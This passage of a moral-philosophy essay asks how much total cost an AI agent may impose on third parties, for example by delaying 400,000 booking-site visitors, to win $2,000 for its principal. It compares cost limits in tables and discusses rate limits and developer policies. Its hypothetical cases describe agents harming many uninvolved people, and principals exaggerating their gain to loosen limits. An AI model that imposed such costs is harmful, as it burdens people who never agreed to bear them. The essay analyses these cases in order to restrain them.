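If the principal can't pass his permission to favour himself on to the AI, the AI is like a bystander who has nothing to gain and must weigh everyone's interests equally. A strong reason to see the AI this way is that Scheffler defends the permission by appealing to people's special concern for their own projects. The principal has that concern for his $2,000, but his AI would presumably lose nothing if he didn't get it.

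However, a completely impartial AI would make a poor assistant. If its principal asked for help choosing a birthday present, it might have to tell him to give the money to famine relief. We can avoid this by letting people pass on to an AI their permission to forgo a greater good, but not their permission to impose costs on others. The AI may then work on its principal's projects even when it could do more good elsewhere, but it must give full weight to any costs it imposes on other people.

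This resembles Scheffler's no-harm version of the permission, which turned out to be far too strict for people with savings, because they could always do more good by giving the money away. An AI can partly escape this problem because it has no right to give away its principal's savings without his consent, so we don't have to compare its act with that option. If it can only act or do nothing, it may delay 400,000 people for a gain of $2,000.

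The table shows how many people the AI may delay by one second, depending on whose standpoint it takes.

| | The AI uses the principal's permission (*M* = 10) | The AI counts imposed costs impartially (*M* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total-cost limit | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Largest-cost limit (*K* = 1) | Any number | Any number |
| Relevance limit (*r* = 1/100) | Any number | Any number |

The largest-cost limit gives the same result in both columns because it doesn't favour the principal when *K* is 1. Under the relevance limit, the AI's standpoint starts to matter once the individual costs are large enough to count. If 500 people would lose $20 each, the total of $10,000 is within the limit when *M* is 10 but not when *M* is 1.

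#### Can everyone use the same proxy?

A further difficulty arises if a request alone is enough to vest a permission. Suppose you and two strangers are drowning, and all three of you call out to the same lifeguard. If your call gives her permission to save you instead of the strangers, she no longer has to save the two, even though they called out as well. Most people would think a public lifeguard still has to save the two.

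Perhaps you can give this permission only to somebody who has agreed to act for you in particular, such as a bodyguard. It is unclear whether an AI is more like the bodyguard or the lifeguard. The copy that works for the principal has no other client at that moment. But many of the visitors may use copies of the same model, and one developer decides how all the copies treat them.

### Which limit could an AI follow?

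Even if one limit is morally correct, an AI may not have the information to apply it. To use the total-cost limit, it has to estimate how many people its act will affect and how much they will lose on average. It also has to find out how busy the site is. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals, a server that can handle *μ* requests a second and receives *λ* takes an average of

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

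seconds to answer each one. Suppose the server can handle 1,000 requests a second. If it receives 500, an answer takes two thousandths of a second, and nine more requests a second make almost no difference. If it already receives 990, an answer takes a tenth of a second, and the same nine extra requests raise this to a full second. The AI can't calculate the cost just from the number of requests it sends.

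The largest-cost limit is harder to apply than it seems, because the AI needs to know how much the worst-affected person would lose, and an average waiting time doesn't show this. The number of people also matters, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who would lose a lot. Suppose that one visitor in a million would miss the last seat on a flight home if her page loaded a second late, and that this would cost her more than $2,000. A group of 100 visitors would almost certainly include nobody like her, while a group of 10 million would include about ten.

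On the ex post view, the AI therefore has to consider the number of people after all, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone with a lot to lose. On the ex ante view, it can ignore these visitors if it cannot identify them, since each faces only a tiny risk. Under the total-cost limit, it has to count their losses either way, and ten such losses would add more than $20,000 to the $50,000 in Case A.

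The relevance limit requires the most information. The AI needs the number of people who would lose more than the threshold and their total loss, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Small mistakes can have very large effects. With a gain of $2,000 and *r* at 1/100, the AI may take $20 from each of 1,000 people. If it underestimates that loss by a dollar, its calculation will put no limit on how many people it may affect. Under the total-cost limit, the same mistake raises the number only from 1,000 to 1,052.

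#### When the principal exaggerates

The AI also has to estimate the principal's gain, which he has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an act would gain him $200 and cost each person affected $5, but he tells the AI that he would gain $2,000. With *M* at 10, *K* at 1 and *r* at 1/100, the AI would conclude that it may affect the following numbers of people.

| | If it knows the true gain | If it believes him |
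|---|---|---|
| Total-cost limit | 400 | 4,000 |
| Largest-cost limit | Any number | Any number |
| Relevance limit | 400 | Any number |

If a principal exaggerates their gain tenfold, the AI can affect ten times as many people under the total-cost limit. Under the relevance limit, the same exaggeration can remove the restriction altogether, because a loss of $5 counts against a gain of $200 but not against one of $2,000. An AI that can't check what its principal says therefore has a practical reason to avoid the relevance limit, even if that limit is right in principle.

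#### Leaving the estimate to the site

The booking site is better able to measure these costs, because it can track how busy it is and how long people wait. It could set a maximum number of requests, and the AI could obey that limit. Zhang and Xu include such rate limits in their proposal for *certified delegation*, under which a site must admit agents that meet certain standards but may turn away others. They don't want to give sites complete discretion, because a site might exclude useful agents just to protect its own business.

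Rate limits would prevent Case A on any well-run site, but they don't solve the problem in general. The operator of the site in our example might set the limit to protect its servers and care much less about how long people wait. The problem is harder still with email, because a million recipients have separate inboxes and no single site handles all the messages.

People also limit one another's behaviour by complaining, but this works badly with AI agents. Chocron and colleagues explain that someone affected by an agent may see what it does but be unable to find out who deployed it. The company that hosts the underlying model has records linked to the customer's account, but no efficient way to match them with a complaint. The researchers propose that an authorised body put a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search its records for that phrase.

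This could help an email provider or a booking site that has lost a lot of money, but nobody would start such a search over half a cent. If an AI's act is wrong only because of the total, the people who bear the cost are unlikely to stop it, so the AI would have to apply the limit itself.

### When one model answers millions of people

Murphy's objection to imagining that everyone accepts some rule is much weaker when a developer decides how a model should behave. If a model with millions of users gives the same answer whenever one of them asks for the $2,000, its answer works like a rule that people actually follow.

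Even if hardly anyone asks, people can lose more on average than they gain. Suppose that all 10 million visitors use the same model and are equally likely to ask it for the $2,000. If a fraction *f* of them ask in a given year, each person gains *f* × $2,000 on average. Each of the *f* × 10 million requests costs everyone else half a cent, so each person loses about *f* × $50,000. The loss is about 25 times the average gain, whatever *f* is.

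For example, if one person in 10,000 asks, there are 1,000 acts a year. Everybody loses about $5 in exchange for a one-in-10,000 chance of gaining $2,000, which is worth 20 cents. Before they know who will ask, all the users would be better off with a model that refuses. This is Fried's reasoning about shared risks, and a model that everyone uses gives people nearly the equal prospects that her argument depends on. The result would be different for someone who expects to ask far more often than others, such as a professional ticket reseller.

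#### Users and everyone else

The argument also fails if only a few of the visitors use the model. Suppose 100,000 of them do, and one in 100 of these users asks each year. There are again 1,000 acts, so everybody still loses about $5, but each user now gains $20 on average. Users therefore have a net gain of about $15 on average, while the other 9.9 million people lose about $5 each and get nothing in return. If each act costs every person half a cent, users have a net gain on average as long as there are fewer than 400,000 of them.

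A developer with few customers could please them by taking from other people, while a developer that served everyone would mostly be taking from its own customers. This gives new companies a reason to offer permissive models. Each person also has a reason to prefer a permissive model for himself, even if he wants everyone else's to refuse. If one developer forbids the act, some of its customers may move to a rival, and the visitors will still lose the same seconds.

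#### Which requests should the model consider together?

The total-cost limit allows the model to answer each request separately, without knowing what its other copies are doing. In Case A, the total cost of a single act is 25 times its gain, however many other people ask, as long as each extra act brings the same gain and causes the same delay.

Under the other two limits, the copies would need a shared record. If we apply the relevance limit to all the acts together, with *r* at 1/100, the model may agree to the first 3,999 requests but must refuse the next one, because each person's loss would then reach $20. The largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 would let it agree to 400,000. The developer would then have to decide who gets to make the permitted requests, for example by lottery.

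Each developer could keep such a record for its own model, but a visitor has no reason to care which model delays her. If ten developers each allowed 3,999 requests, she would lose almost $200. The developers would have to share one record, which would also have to cover models that people run on their own computers.

A limit that depends on what every other agent has already done would be difficult to enforce, especially on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents under the control of one organisation with agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs all of them. In the open setting, failures appear across whole populations of agents, and the organisation that deployed any one agent can't prevent them on its own.

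#### What developers currently ask for

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists the number of people affected among the factors to weigh when an action might cause harm, along with how severe and reversible the harm would be. It also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best overall way to respond. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instructs its models to limit damaging side effects, taking particular care with those that are hard to reverse. Both documents leave the weighing to judgment and set no multiplier or relevance threshold.

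Imagining everyone who might send a message doesn't by itself lead to the total-cost limit. If only one person would ever ask for the $2,000, the best policy under the largest-cost limit is still to help him. But a model with millions of users will rarely receive a request that only one person would make, and it usually can't tell how many people are making the same request. If it follows the largest-cost limit and wrongly assumes that no one else is asking, it could cost each visitor thousands of dollars. If it follows the total-cost limit and wrongly assumes that many people are asking, the principal misses out on $2,000.
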